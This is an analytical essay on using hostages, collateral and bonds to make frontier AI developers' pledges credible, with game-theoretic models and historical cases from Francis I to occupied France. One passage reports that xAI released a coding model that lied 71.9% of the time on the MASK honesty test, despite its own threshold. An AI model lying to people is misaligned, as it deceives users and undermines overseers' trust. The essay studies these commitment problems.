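# Hostages, collateral and bonds as guarantees for the pledges of leading AI developers

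## How a hostage makes a promise believable, and why an AI leader's promise is a hard case

In the economics of contracts, a hostage is a person or asset that a promiser values and agrees to forfeit if it breaks its promise. Kings once gave up their sons to secure treaties. A mining company deposits money against the cost of cleaning up its site, and a homebuyer agrees that the bank may take the house if the payments stop. The poster puts up the hostage, and the holder keeps it or may seize it. Collateral is an asset that the holder may seize after a breach. A bond is a sum of money that the poster forfeits after a breach, or a guarantor's promise to pay such a sum. All of them reduce what the promiser would gain by cheating, so people can rely on its word without having to trust its character.

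The same device might secure promises about artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies and states have a real chance of being first to build very powerful AI. These frontrunners may promise to share the wealth, not to use a lead to dominate everyone else, or to keep safety rules even when the rules become expensive. The Windfall Clause, a proposed contract under which AI companies would give away part of any extreme profits, is a promise about wealth. Such pledges are unusually hard to believe because they are made before anyone knows who will win and fall due only after someone has won.

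### Promises that fall due after the race

Before the race ends, a frontrunner needs capital, staff, chips, permits and the patience of governments, and a pledge helps to get them. After it has won, it has already had the benefit of the pledge, and only the burden of keeping it remains. Economists use the term time inconsistency for this problem, in which a promise that was worth making is no longer worth keeping when it falls due. The temptation to renege is whatever the promiser would gain by breaking the pledge. Sincerity does not remove the problem, because outsiders cannot check it and the people who made the pledge may no longer be in charge when it matters. In work on the causes of war, the political scientist Robert Powell argued that states face the same problem when power shifts between them.

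In some circumstances, a frontrunner would do better without this loophole. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still suffer any catastrophe.

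In that setting a firm can gain by limiting its own options. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, if a firm convincingly commits itself to slower, safer work, its competitors should slow down too, and the whole field can end up better off. The commitment has to be credible, because competitors will not slow down for an announcement that the firm can withdraw next quarter. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore list commitment devices among the policies that can improve outcomes in some environments, along with industry consolidation and a cautious public entrant.

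Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not expect all rivals to respond that way. He does not regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and he writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that some companies close behind the frontier would see another firm's pause as an opportunity. The disagreement is probably more about beliefs than logic. In the Chicago model, catastrophe harms every firm, and every firm takes that into account. A competitor that thinks the danger is imaginary has much less reason to ease off when the leader does. So the case for wanting to be bound is decent, but it is weaker the less rivals worry about the danger.

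### Two pledges with nothing behind them

Anthropic, Karnofsky's employer, provides the clearest recent example of an unsecured pledge that did not hold. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. The company pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. As Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the pledge always had exceptions. The original text let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

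Anthropic withdrew the commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the more demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and adds that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently voiced concern that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

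Anthropic retained one conditional pledge, which is close to the kind that matters most here. If it has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The pledge lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges whether it leads, and its board can change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still includes the appendix on competitors. In an April revision, Anthropic (2026) also made explicit that it can pause whenever it sees fit, though it is equally free to continue.

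Williams and Freund report that after Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, people who had read it as binding had less confidence in the company's other commitments. Williams and Freund accept most of the company's reasoning and prefer candour to a promise that it would not have kept. Reputation is a hostage of sorts, but it is worth much less to a company that has already won than to one that must keep raising money and hiring.

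A bond would have made withdrawal expensive, but it might also have biased the company's assessments of its own systems. As the higher thresholds came nearer, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because a different finding would have obliged the company to stop. (Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls.) Money at stake would have added to that pressure, and the company was judging its own case. A bond therefore needs someone other than the company that posts it to rule on whether a breach has happened.

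Karnofsky's more basic objection is that nobody can foresee AI well enough to write good binding rules, so a company may do harm by keeping its word. This objection seems to me stronger against detailed safety rules than against a promise to share money, because the merits of sharing money depend less on technical forecasts.

Nobody holds an asset they could seize if a company breaks the White House Accord on Super Intelligence either, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explained in "What's In A Name?". Reuters (December 2026) reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with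 minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Auditors may well make a breach easier to see. Even without such an asset at stake, a company that broke a commitment would risk the administration's displeasure, which could harm it.

Even where a law penalizes broken safety pledges, the penalty can be tiny. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares that figure with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. A $1 million bond would be one 730,000th of the company's value. Gallagher also describes how xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing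 that the rule did not apply to coding models.

### The trust game

The theory of how large a hostage must be starts from a small model called the trust game, which Raub (2009) uses to survey the field in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*. One player decides whether to trust the other. If the first player trusts, the second decides whether to honour or abuse that trust.

Here a government has the first role and an AI developer has the second. The government decides whether to let the developer build ahead of everyone else in return for a pledge to share the proceeds. If the government refuses, the developer gets P, say zero dollars. If the government agrees, the developer gets R, say 60 billion dollars, for keeping its pledge, or T, say 100 billion, for breaking it. The government prefers a kept pledge to a refusal, and a refusal to a broken pledge. The developer's temptation to renege is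 T − R, which is 40 billion dollars in this example.

The government can predict that the developer will cheat once it has the go-ahead, because cheating yields 100 and keeping the promise yields only 60. The government therefore refuses, and both end up worse off than if they had made the deal and the developer had kept it. Good intentions at the start don't change this, because the developer will face the same choice again later.

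Repeated dealings often give people a reason to keep their promises. A supplier that cheats loses the next order, and other customers hear about it. Raub notes that this fails in one-off encounters, and also when a "golden opportunity" makes cheating so attractive that the prospect of later punishment cannot outweigh it. Winning an AI race looks like an extreme case, because the prize is huge and the winner may no longer need anyone's business.

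Now let the developer move first and post a hostage that it values at K, which it loses if and only if the government trusts it and it then cheats. Cheating now yields T − K and honesty still yields R. The developer keeps its pledge if

K > T − R.

The government can see this and agrees to the deal. In the example, the developer would gain 40 billion dollars by cheating, so any hostage worth more than that to the developer is enough. It doesn't have to be worth as much as the whole prize. If the arrangement works, the developer never loses the hostage, so a selfish developer has good reason to offer one voluntarily.

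A hostage can also make a promise believable without a court to enforce it. Raub repeats a story from the economist Thomas Schelling about a kidnapper who loses her nerve and wants to release her prisoner, but fears he will go to the police. He can confess something shameful he has done or, if there is nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of her. Either would give her something to reveal if he talked. Raub's own example is a professional who buys a house near a new job. His employer is about to pay for his training, and having bought the house, he would have to move again if he quit early.

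The simple game assumes that arranging the hostage costs nothing, that the holder gets no use from it, and that an honest poster never loses it through bad luck. It also assumes that an institution exists through which to post a hostage. Raub's fuller 2004 model relaxes the first three assumptions, and these changes matter for AI.

A forfeited hostage can compensate the truster as well as deter cheating. Things can go wrong even when the promiser behaves well, and if that risk is high, the truster will agree only if the hostage is worth something to it. If the risk is low, deterrence is enough. In experiments that Raub cites, compensation had a strong effect on whether people trusted each other. Money can compensate a public that never received its promised share of AI profits, but it is hard to think of anything that would compensate for a catastrophe or the loss of self-government. For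 pledges about safety and power, the hostage therefore has to work almost entirely by deterrence.

Posting a hostage can also reveal information about the promiser. The fuller model has two kinds of promiser, one that could cheat and one that has no opportunity to, and the truster cannot tell them apart. Posting distinguishes them only if the reliable kind suffers less trouble and loses less flexibility by doing it. An employee with no prospect of outside offers gives up little bargaining power by buying that house, so the purchase suggests that he will stay. In an AI race, the developer that is not going to win is the one with no opportunity to break a pledge about winning. It gives up little by signing, so a readiness to post a hostage may reveal poor prospects instead of good faith.

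Raub shows that a hostage can be too large if the poster might lose it through no fault of its own. The simple game has no such limit, so a developer would willingly post its entire worth, which Raub finds implausible. If q is the chance of losing the hostage through bad luck, an honest poster in the simplest version expects R − qK, and it will refuse the deal if that is less than P. The hostage, K, must therefore stay below (R − P)/q. If the developer gains 60 billion dollars from the deal, the ceiling is 300 billion when q is 20% and 100 billion when q is 60%.

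Whether a developer can reasonably stake a large sum on a pledge depends on what it promised. A company knows whether it has paid a promised share of its profits. But even a very careful company may break a promise that its models will cause no serious harm, so it would be right to balk at staking a fortune on that.

### Williamson's buyer and supplier

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, describes a more commercial case that shows why the holder's view of the hostage matters too. A buyer places an order, and the supplier builds capacity to fill it. Later the buyer learns what the goods are worth to it and either confirms or cancels the order.

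The supplier has two technologies to choose from. General-purpose equipment can serve other customers if the buyer cancels, and costs v₁ to run. Specialised equipment costs only v₂ to run but requires an investment k that is useless for anything else. Williamson lets the goods turn out to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the buyer, all values being equally likely. A single firm that owned both sides would produce whenever the goods were worth more than the running cost. Its expected gain would be (1 − v₁)²/2 with general equipment and (1 − v₂)²/2 − k with specialised equipment, so it would specialise if

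k < [(1 − v₂)² − (1 − v₁)²]/2.

Suppose the scale is multiplied by a hundred, running costs are 70 with general equipment and 30 with specialised equipment, and the specialised equipment requires a sunk investment of 10. The single firm expects to gain 4.5 with general equipment and 14.5 with specialised, so it chooses to specialise.

When the two firms are separate, a cancellation leaves the supplier with useless equipment. If the equipment is portable, like a set of dies, the buyer can own it and lend it to the supplier, but Williamson is interested in cases where that is impossible. If the supplier receives a price p on delivery and nothing on cancellation, it must charge v₂ + k/(1 − p) to break even, which comes to 50 in the example. The buyer then cancels whenever the goods are worth less than 50 to it, even though they would cost only 30 to make, so some trades that would have benefited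 both sides do not happen.

Now the buyer posts a hostage, which it values at h and forfeits to the supplier if it cancels. The supplier values the hostage at αh, where α lies between 0 and 1. The buyer therefore confirms the order whenever the goods are worth more to it than the price minus h. If h equals k and α equals 1, the supplier recovers its investment whether the buyer confirms or cancels. It can charge v₂ + k, or 40, and the buyer confirms whenever the goods are worth more than 30, just as the single firm would have done.

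| Arrangement | Price | Buyer confirms if the goods are worth more than | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General equipment, no hostage | 70 | 70 | 4.5 |
| Specialised equipment, no hostage | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Specialised equipment, hostage of 10 that the supplier also values at 10 | 40 | 30 | 14.5 |
| Specialised equipment, hostage of 10 that is useless to the supplier | about 45.5 | about 35.5 | about 10.8 |

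The supplier breaks even in every row, so the buyer gets the whole benefit of a good hostage through a lower price. With a hostage that the supplier cannot use, the buyer does worse than with none. In Raub's simple game, such a hostage did no harm, because an honest poster never lost it. Williamson's buyer sometimes cancels for ordinary business reasons, and each time the value of the forfeited hostage is wasted.

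Williamson considers using cash, which both sides value fully, but backs away from the idea because a holder who values an asset may want to keep it. The expropriation hazard is the risk that the holder keeps or seizes the asset even though the poster has kept its promise. A supplier holding a bond might provoke a cancellation by withholding information or doing the bare minimum the contract demands. It might also claim to have invested more than it did and collect a bond sized to the larger figure. Honest parties can fall into disputes too, since every complex contract has gaps and whoever has the money is in a good position to haggle over them.

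Williamson illustrates the hazard with a king who must send one of his two daughters abroad as a hostage, purely to show that he is serious. He loves them equally, so either would prove his sincerity, but he should send "the ugly one" because the foreign court has less reason to keep her. On this view, the best hostage is something the poster values highly but the holder has no interest in keeping.

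Businesses use milder versions. A franchise company may require its franchisees to rent their land from it on short leases, so that a franchisee who lets quality slip can lose the site and, with it, the money spent on the outlet. The house near the office works the same way, since the employer has no use for it.

The "ugly princess", a hostage that only the poster values, doesn't compensate the truster if the promise is broken. A supplier who needs compensation would much prefer a hostage that it also values. But a poster who fears that the holder will expropriate such a hostage will demand better terms or refuse to post it. Williamson suggests arbitration by people who know the trade, or an exchange in which each side exposes something to the other, but concedes that every feasible arrangement may be flawed.

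A government or a rival would probably hold the hostage for an AI pledge, and either would have obvious uses for a leading developer's money, shares or technology.

### When the holder may not be able to collect

Raub's and Williamson's holders always get the hostage when they are entitled to it. A government that tries to collect from the winner of an AI race might not. Let p now stand for the chance that the holder actually seizes the asset after a breach. A promiser that cheats expects T − pK, so the hostage binds only if

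pK > T − R.

In the earlier example, the developer could gain 40 billion dollars by cheating. A bond of 50 billion would deter it if seizure were certain. If the chance of seizure is 70%, however, the developer expects to lose only 35 billion by cheating, so it cheats. The bond deters cheating only if the chance of seizure is above 80%. A somewhat larger bond can make up for modest doubts about enforcement. At a 70% chance of seizure, anything above about 57 billion is enough.

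The calculation must also include the expropriation hazard. If an honest poster loses the asset with probability q, honesty yields R − qK, and the condition becomes (p − q)K > T − R. Suppose the holder would seize the bond in 90% of breaches but also in 20% of cases where the developer had behaved. The effective deterrent is again 70% of 50 billion, which is too small. If the holder would take the asset either way, the bond does not deter a breach. Governments that want to secure pledges therefore need a reputation for returning assets when developers comply as well as for seizing them after a breach.

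A larger bond cannot fix a temptation that grows with success. If the gain from reneging turns out to be $4 trillion instead of $40 billion, the $50 billion bond covers 1.25% of it, even when seizure is certain. Better planning could not have avoided this, because a developer can post only what it owns today, while the temptation depends on what the winner will own later. If OpenAI staked its entire $730 billion valuation, it would cover 18% of a $4 trillion gain and have nothing left to compete with.

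In practice, this wealth limit is the main difference between AI pledges and mine clean-ups or building contracts, where everyone knows roughly what a breach would be worth. A guarantor can add its own wealth to the poster's, but that wealth is also finite, and the guarantor would have to recover the money from a company that has just broken its word. Alternatively, the developer can post something whose value grows with its success, such as its own shares. K then rises with T, and the guarantee depends on whether the holder can still seize the asset.

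The formula partly hides a related problem. K is the value of the hostage to the poster, and it can shrink while the asset itself stays the same. Fifty billion dollars could be most of a frontrunner's wealth before it succeeds and a negligible share afterwards. Bankers speak of wrong-way risk when security fails in the circumstances that make default likely. Here, wrong-way collateral means security that loses its worth or stops deterring the poster just when a breach becomes likely. Victory could increase the temptation to breach, make the hostage matter less to the poster and weaken the holder's power to seize it, all at once. Williamson's buyer, by contrast, cancels when business is bad, which is when losing the hostage hurts more.

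### What to ask of each asset

The inequality turns into four questions that apply to any proposed hostage, from a prince to a data centre:

- Does the poster still care about the asset after it has won?
- Can the holder still take it?
- Will the holder choose to take it?
- Is the asset safe from the holder for as long as the poster keeps its promise?

The chance of seizure depends on both the holder's ability and its willingness, which can fail for different reasons. Some holders had royal children locked in their castles but were unwilling to harm them. A government may have every legal right to seize a company's bond but hesitate because its army and tax revenue have come to depend on that company. Whoever posts the hostage or bond will anticipate this reluctance, so the threat deters less than the size of the asset suggests.

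The answers also depend on how far ahead the winner gets. Under economic dominance, the winner is enormously wealthy, but courts and governments can still enforce the law against it. It could buy excellent lawyers and considerable political sympathy, which would somewhat reduce the chance of seizure, but not to a negligible level. The binding constraint at this level is the wealth limit. Fixed sums look useless against the largest fortunes but adequate against moderate ones, and assets that grow with the company look better in both cases.

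A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its owner can impose its will on every other actor, including courts and governments. The chance of seizure is then close to zero, so no value of K satisfies the condition, because even a very large hostage does not deter an owner who is almost certain to keep it. The owner could also take back whatever it had posted, except perhaps things it cannot recover even by force, such as knowledge that its rivals have already learned and put to use.

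A lead might also pass through the first condition before reaching the second. The holder could then still act for a while, but only by guessing where the lead is heading and seizing the asset before the promiser has clearly broken its promise. Each wrong guess would take a hostage from a promiser that had kept its word, and a frontrunner that foresaw this would be more reluctant to post one.

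## Royal hostages: the sons of Francis I and other people given to secure treaties

In February 1525, troops of the Holy Roman Emperor, Charles V, captured Francis I of France at the battle of Pavia in Italy. Charles, who also ruled Spain and the Netherlands, wanted the duchy of Burgundy, which France had taken from his family half a century before. In January 1526 Francis, by then a prisoner in Madrid, promised to hand it over in return for his freedom. He argued that only the king could carry out the transfer, so he had to go home first. Charles would therefore lose his prisoner before he received the land, and he asked for the king's sons as security.

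### The Treaty of Madrid

Francis promised to hand over all of Burgundy within six weeks of his release, and to have the French estates, the assemblies that represented the realm, ratify the treaty within four months. He renounced his claims to Naples, Milan, Genoa and Asti, promised ships, soldiers and money for the Emperor's next Italian campaign, and agreed to marry Charles's sister Eleanor. *Marriage contract no. 392*, in the University of Marburg's Dynastic marriage contracts in the early modern period, summarises the treaty clause by clause. If Francis missed the deadlines, he was to return to prison and Charles was to free the hostages. If he did not return, the boys would stay in custody. Church penalties backed the whole treaty.

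Charles let the French choose between sending Francis's two eldest sons and sending the eldest with twelve of the greatest nobles, according to a contemporary summary in British History Online's *Spain*, a collection of state papers. Francis's mother, Louise of Savoy, who was governing France in his absence, sent the two boys. A second son mattered less while a third remained at home, and France would need its surviving commanders if the war resumed. She probably knew that it would, because the previous August Francis had secretly sworn before witnesses that any surrender of Burgundy under coercion would be void.

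On 17 March 1526 two boats met at a raft in the middle of the river Bidassoa, on the Spanish border. Francis embraced his sons, who were eight and six, and went ashore in France while they went ashore in Spain. He then delayed ratifying the treaty and later refused. By 22 May he had joined the Pope, Venice, Florence and the Duke of Milan in a league against Charles. One of the league's aims was to buy the boys back for two million crowns. The Cambridge historian Stanley Leathes notes that Charles's chancellor had warned all along against relying on French promises. The Pope's membership of the league also made the church penalties seem a rather weak threat.

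Charles refused the money and kept the boys. When he refused again in January 1528, France and England declared war on him. Charles accused Francis of breaking his word as a knight and offered to prove it in single combat, but the duel never took place. Francis's rejection of the treaty had drawn both approval and outrage at home and abroad, as *Propagande et polémique après la défaite de Pavie (1525)* (2016) describes, and he had kept his allies.

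The war went badly for France. Plague destroyed its army outside Naples, and its best admiral changed sides. In August 1529 the king's mother and the Emperor's aunt negotiated the Treaty of Cambrai, which confirmed the Treaty of Madrid except for the surrender of Burgundy. Charles reserved his claim to the duchy and accepted two million crowns for the princes. *Marriage contract no. 142* (Dynastic marriage contracts in the early modern period) required him to release them by March 1530. They were not handed over until the evening of 1 July, according to a letter from one of Eleanor's attendants printed in *Spain* (British History Online). The boys had spent more than four years and three months in custody. Their grandmother had sent an usher to see them the previous September, and he was horrified by their conditions.

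### What the breach cost Francis

A hostage secures a promise only if the person who gave the hostage expects to lose more than he gains by breaking it. Francis valued his sons enough to offer a fortune for them. In December 1527 he called an assembly to help raise the money, and the Church offered 1.3 million livres while the towns guaranteed 1.2 million crowns. Yet he would not give up Burgundy for his sons. He also made war on Charles while Charles held them, which suggests he didn't expect Charles to harm them.

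The breach did not cost Francis his sons. It cost him several years of their childhood and the price of getting them back. Let d stand for how much the poster minds the delay, and r for the ransom it expects to pay. If the holder will eventually sell the hostage back, the full value K drops out of the poster's calculation, and the hostage deters a breach only if

d + r > T − R.

Suppose an AI developer would gain 40 billion dollars by breaking its pledge and has posted an asset that it values at 50 billion. Permanent forfeiture would deter it. But if it expects to buy the asset back for 25 billion after a delay that costs it another 5 billion, cheating leaves it 10 billion better off. The ransom has to fall between what the asset is worth to the holder and what the developer would pay. So a hostage that the holder cannot use, which Williamson recommended as the safest kind to post, may also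 be the cheapest to buy back.

Charles had taken the boys to secure Burgundy, which he never got, but he did get most of the other things Francis had promised him at Madrid. It is hard to say how much of this he owed to the hostages, because France had by then lost the war in Italy and would have had to withdraw anyway. The hostages certainly brought in money, and their father's wish to recover them may have hastened the peace.

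The bargain also differed from Raub's trust game, where either side could walk away. Francis was in prison and had reason to sign almost anything, so his willingness to send his sons revealed very little about his intentions. A frontrunner that posts collateral because a government would otherwise withhold chips or permits gives equally weak evidence of good faith, so the collateral has to deter a breach even if the frontrunner is insincere.

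### King Stephen and John Marshal's son

Charles never threatened to kill the princes, but King Stephen of England threatened to kill a hostage at Newbury in 1152, and that failed too. Stephen was fighting his cousin Matilda for the throne and besieging a castle that a minor baron, John Marshal, held for her. Friedman retells the story in *The Hostage Problem*. John offered to surrender if no relief arrived within three days, and gave his young son William as a hostage. Stephen took his army elsewhere, and John used the truce to bring in food and soldiers. When the king returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William, who decades later governed England as regent.

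The story comes from a biography written after William's death in 1219, so it may have been embellished in the nearly seventy years after the events. Friedman concludes that Stephen overestimated how much the boy mattered to his father, which is possible, since William had a brother at home. But John may equally have loved his son and judged correctly that the king was too soft to kill him. His boast doesn't show which is true, because a father who wanted to save his son would also have pretended not to care. Stephen needed a different hostage if John was indifferent to William, but if John was counting on mercy, a more precious son would have helped only if Stephen had been more willing to harm him.

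Either way, Stephen had nothing to gain by carrying out the threat. Once John had resupplied the castle, killing William could not force its surrender. It would have shamed Stephen, given the family a reason for revenge and destroyed a hostage he might still trade. Charles was in the same position, since he could ransom the princes for two million crowns only if they were alive. The holder of a hostage therefore also has a time-inconsistency problem, because a threat worth making before a breach is not worth carrying out afterwards.

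Williamson's advice to send the less attractive princess and Friedman's similar case for giving a son instead of a cash deposit both look weaker here, because after a breach the holder of such a hostage gains nothing by imposing the forfeit except the satisfaction of following through on the threat.

### The king who went back

Unlike Francis I, the earlier French king John II went back into captivity voluntarily. English troops captured him at Poitiers in 1356, and the Treaty of Brétigny in 1360 set his ransom at three million crowns. After a first instalment the English let him go home to raise the rest, holding two of his sons and a large group of nobles and townsmen as security. One of the sons, Louis of Anjou, fled in 1363. John returned to captivity in London in January 1364 and died there in April. He may have hoped to renegotiate the ransom, which was badly in arrears, but he also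 seems to have felt dishonoured by his son's flight.

Charles's lawyers wrote this remedy into the Treaty of Madrid, and Francis ignored it. The two kings had given similar undertakings, and their captors could not reliably tell beforehand which of them would keep his word. A treaty that relies on voluntary return gives no protection against someone willing to break his promise, which is the risk it is supposed to cover.

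Louis's flight also exposed a practical weakness of using people as security. A hostage who escapes takes part of the guarantee with him, whether or not the party that posted him has broken its word. Some of the assets that a technology company might post, such as skilled staff, could also leave by choice, unlike gold.

### Broken agreements and rare executions

These cases fit a wider pattern. In principle, the guarantee rested on a threat to the hostage's life. But in *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012), a history of the practice from late antiquity to the Hundred Years War, Kosto found that people often broke agreements secured by hostages and that holders rarely executed the hostages. In *Medieval Hostageship c. 700–c. 1500*, a review of a later collection of essays, Bachrach (2017) reports that one contributor found the same in twelfth-century warfare, even between Christians and Muslims.

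The frequent breaches of treaties secured by hostages are weaker evidence that hostages failed than they seem, because rulers presumably demanded hostages where they trusted the other side least. To know whether hostages helped, one would need to know how often similar promises were broken without them. Executions were rare even though breaches were common, so the chance that a breach would lead to the hostage's execution must have been low. If promises had been kept, the rarity of executions would prove nothing, since there would have been no breaches to punish.

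Even a low chance that a hostage will be killed can deter a breach. If a holder kills the hostage after one breach in twenty, a father will keep his promise when he values his son's life at more than twenty times what he would gain by cheating. Many fathers would have valued their sons that highly, at least when the gain was modest, but a king with a province at stake might not have.

Kosto sees hostages as a political institution and not simply as pledges. Bennett and Weikert (2016) take a similar view in *The State of Play*, their introduction to the essays that Bachrach reviewed. They describe medieval hostageship as often a long-term social contract, closer to fostering a boy in an allied household or marrying a daughter into a rival family than to a modern kidnapping. Rulers also used hostages to display their power. King John of England kept two Scottish princesses at his court after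 a treaty in 1209, and showed off his Scottish hostages at a feast four years later. One contributor suggests that in Anglo-Saxon England the loss of honour and status may have been a greater threat than violence. Olsson (2019), in *The Hostages of the Northmen*, treats hostage exchange in Viking-age Scandinavia as a ritual act in making peace.

This account explains why holders seldom killed anyone, since a dead foster-son cannot help maintain an alliance. But it also implies that the relationship can weaken the threat. According to Friedman, Stephen had grown fond of William by the time he was supposed to kill the boy. And the Treaty of Madrid had everything that should secure a pledge on the social account: the heir to the French throne in custody, a royal marriage, solemn oaths and a European audience. Yet Francis broke it within weeks. Eleanor married him only after he had paid the ransom,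 and the two rulers were at war again by 1536.

Hostages probably helped families and courts that expected to keep dealing with each other, where a breach might be small and a quarrel could be mended. They were poor security for a single very large transfer, such as Francis I's promised handover of Burgundy, after which the promiser no longer needed the holder's goodwill. A pledge by the winner of an AI race looks more like the second case.

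### Making the threat believable

A hostage holder can try to build a reputation for carrying out threats. Friedman argues that Stephen might have improved his chances in the civil war if he had been someone who would kill a hostage even when it served no further purpose, because John would then have been less willing to double-cross him. Killing the hostage after John broke his word would not have changed what John did, but the next baron would have heard that Stephen carried out his threats.

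Cnut, the son of the Danish king Swein, may have reasoned this way. Swein took hostages from across England when he conquered it in 1013. After he died, the English leaders tried to restore their former king, and Cnut had the hostages' hands, noses and ears cut off. Bachrach reports the historian Alice Hicklin's suggestion that Cnut meant them to survive as visible reminders of English faithlessness. Cnut took the English throne in 1016, though nobody can show that the mutilations helped him.

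Building a reputation for punishing breaches is slow and difficult, because the holder needs a series of breaches to punish. A government facing its first broken pledge by a dominant AI company would have no such record. Harshness also does not reassure people who intend to keep their word. King John demanded so many hostages from his own barons that the practice became one of their grievances.

The alternative is to make forfeiture automatic, so that the holder has no decision to make. Friedman's other example is the Norse myth in which the gods want to bind the wolf Fenrir and promise to release him if he cannot break the fetter. Fenrir agrees only if one of them, Tyr, puts his hand in the wolf's mouth. When the gods break their promise, Fenrir bites at once, since he loses nothing by doing so. The gods cheat anyway, because binding the wolf is worth more to them than Tyr's hand. Automatic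 forfeiture can make the penalty certain, but it won't deter cheating if the cheater values the hostage less than the gain from cheating.

A hostage deters only if the person who decides whether to break the promise also suffers the loss. Tyr lost his hand, while all the gods enjoyed the benefit. Something similar happened at Rouen in 1449, when the English commander gave the French eight men to guarantee a surrender agreement that he could not fulfil. The French reclassified them as prisoners of war, which kept them alive. Bachrach notes that the English crown took no responsibility for freeing them, and they had to rely on their families and friends.

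The Treaty of Madrid came fairly close to automatic forfeiture. When Francis defaulted, Charles only had to keep holding his sons, which required no act of cruelty or even a new decision. Detention was therefore a far more believable threat than death, though also a milder one. With money, the parties can make forfeiture harsher by instructing a third party in advance to pay the holder unless the poster proves that it has complied. The holder will have no qualms about taking the money, but the expropriation hazard then returns, because it may also welcome an excuse to take it.

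### Why rulers stopped giving people

The practice of giving hostages declined slowly in the early modern period. As late as 1748, Britain sent two noblemen to France to guarantee that it would return Cape Breton Island. The availability of better alternatives, such as courts, banks and written securities, can't fully explain the decline, because Kosto found that from the eleventh century people used hostages for a wider range of purposes even as law and finance developed.

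According to one of the essays that Bachrach reviewed, English aristocrats were already turning against the use of hostages to secure agreements by the early thirteenth century. Later, as treaties came to bind states more than dynasties, a king's son became less useful as security, because a parliament or ministry might not care enough about him. The 1979 United Nations convention against hostage-taking covers threats to keep detaining someone as well as threats to kill, so the method Charles used to pressure Francis would now be a crime.

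### Princes and posted assets

A son matters as much to his father after a victory as before it, which is not true of a fixed sum of money and is hard to reproduce with any asset. But the choice of hostages in 1526 shows the risk of letting the party that gives the guarantee select it. Louise of Savoy kept the generals and sent the children. A frontrunner with a free choice would likewise offer whatever it least needed to win, so the holder would do better to make the choice.

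The party that gives a hostage may also reduce the hostage's value afterwards. While he was a prisoner, Francis considered abdicating in favour of his eldest son, which would have left Charles holding a man who was no longer king. A company could similarly devalue a pledged subsidiary by moving its best staff and contracts elsewhere. The agreement would have to forbid this, and someone would have to watch for it.

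Governments will probably also face an offer like the one Francis made. A developer that won by breaking its pledge could offer a generous payment to get its asset back, and officials who need money for their budgets might find it hard to refuse. If everyone expects them to accept, the threat of losing the asset deters cheating no more than the likely payment would. Governments could rule out a buy-back in advance, or set its price above the gain from cheating, but they would need to prevent the same officials from waiving the rule.

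Charles could wait for his two million crowns because Francis had no means of taking the boys back. French armies reached Naples but never came near the castle in Spain where they were held. A company with economic dominance would be in roughly the same position, able to pay a large sum to recover its asset but not to seize it. A company with a decisive advantage could take the asset back by force.

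## Territory held as security: France after 1871 and the Rhineland after 1919

A creditor can return land in stages, which Charles V could not do with a hostage prince. If it holds several provinces, it can give one back after each payment and keep the rest. Germany did this in France after the war of 1870–71 and was paid early. The Allies tried something similar in the German Rhineland after 1919. They left the last occupied zone ahead of schedule, and within six years the German army had moved back in.

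### Five billion francs

In the preliminary peace of 26 February 1871, France gave up Alsace and part of Lorraine for good and promised Germany an indemnity of five billion francs. German troops stayed on as security, and *L'occupation allemande de la France (1870-1873)* puts the area they held at nineteen departments (administrative districts). The final treaty, signed in May, required France to pay half a billion within thirty days of its government regaining control of Paris from the revolutionary Commune, and another billion during the year. A further half billion was due on 1 May 1872 and the last three billion on 2 March 1874, with interest at 5%.

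The schedule below combines the *Préliminaires de paix entre l'Empire allemand et la France*, the *Treaty of Frankfurt* and two later Franco-German agreements of 1872 and 1873.

| Total paid by France | Land that German troops then had to leave |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion francs | Somme, Seine-Inférieure and Eure |
| 1.5 billion at the latest | Oise, Seine-et-Oise, Seine-et-Marne, Seine and the Paris forts |
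| 2 billion | Everything except six eastern departments and the fortress of Belfort |
| 2.5 billion | Marne and Haute-Marne |
| All but the last two instalments | The remaining four departments and Belfort, except Verdun and its surroundings |
| 5 billion | Verdun |

Germany had to leave the area around Paris once France had made the third payment of half a billion, but it could leave sooner if it judged that order had returned. The six departments and Belfort served as a *gage*, or pledge, for the last three billion, and Germany could keep no more than 50,000 men there. The Emperor agreed to consider a financial guarantee instead of the land if France offered one that he thought sufficient.

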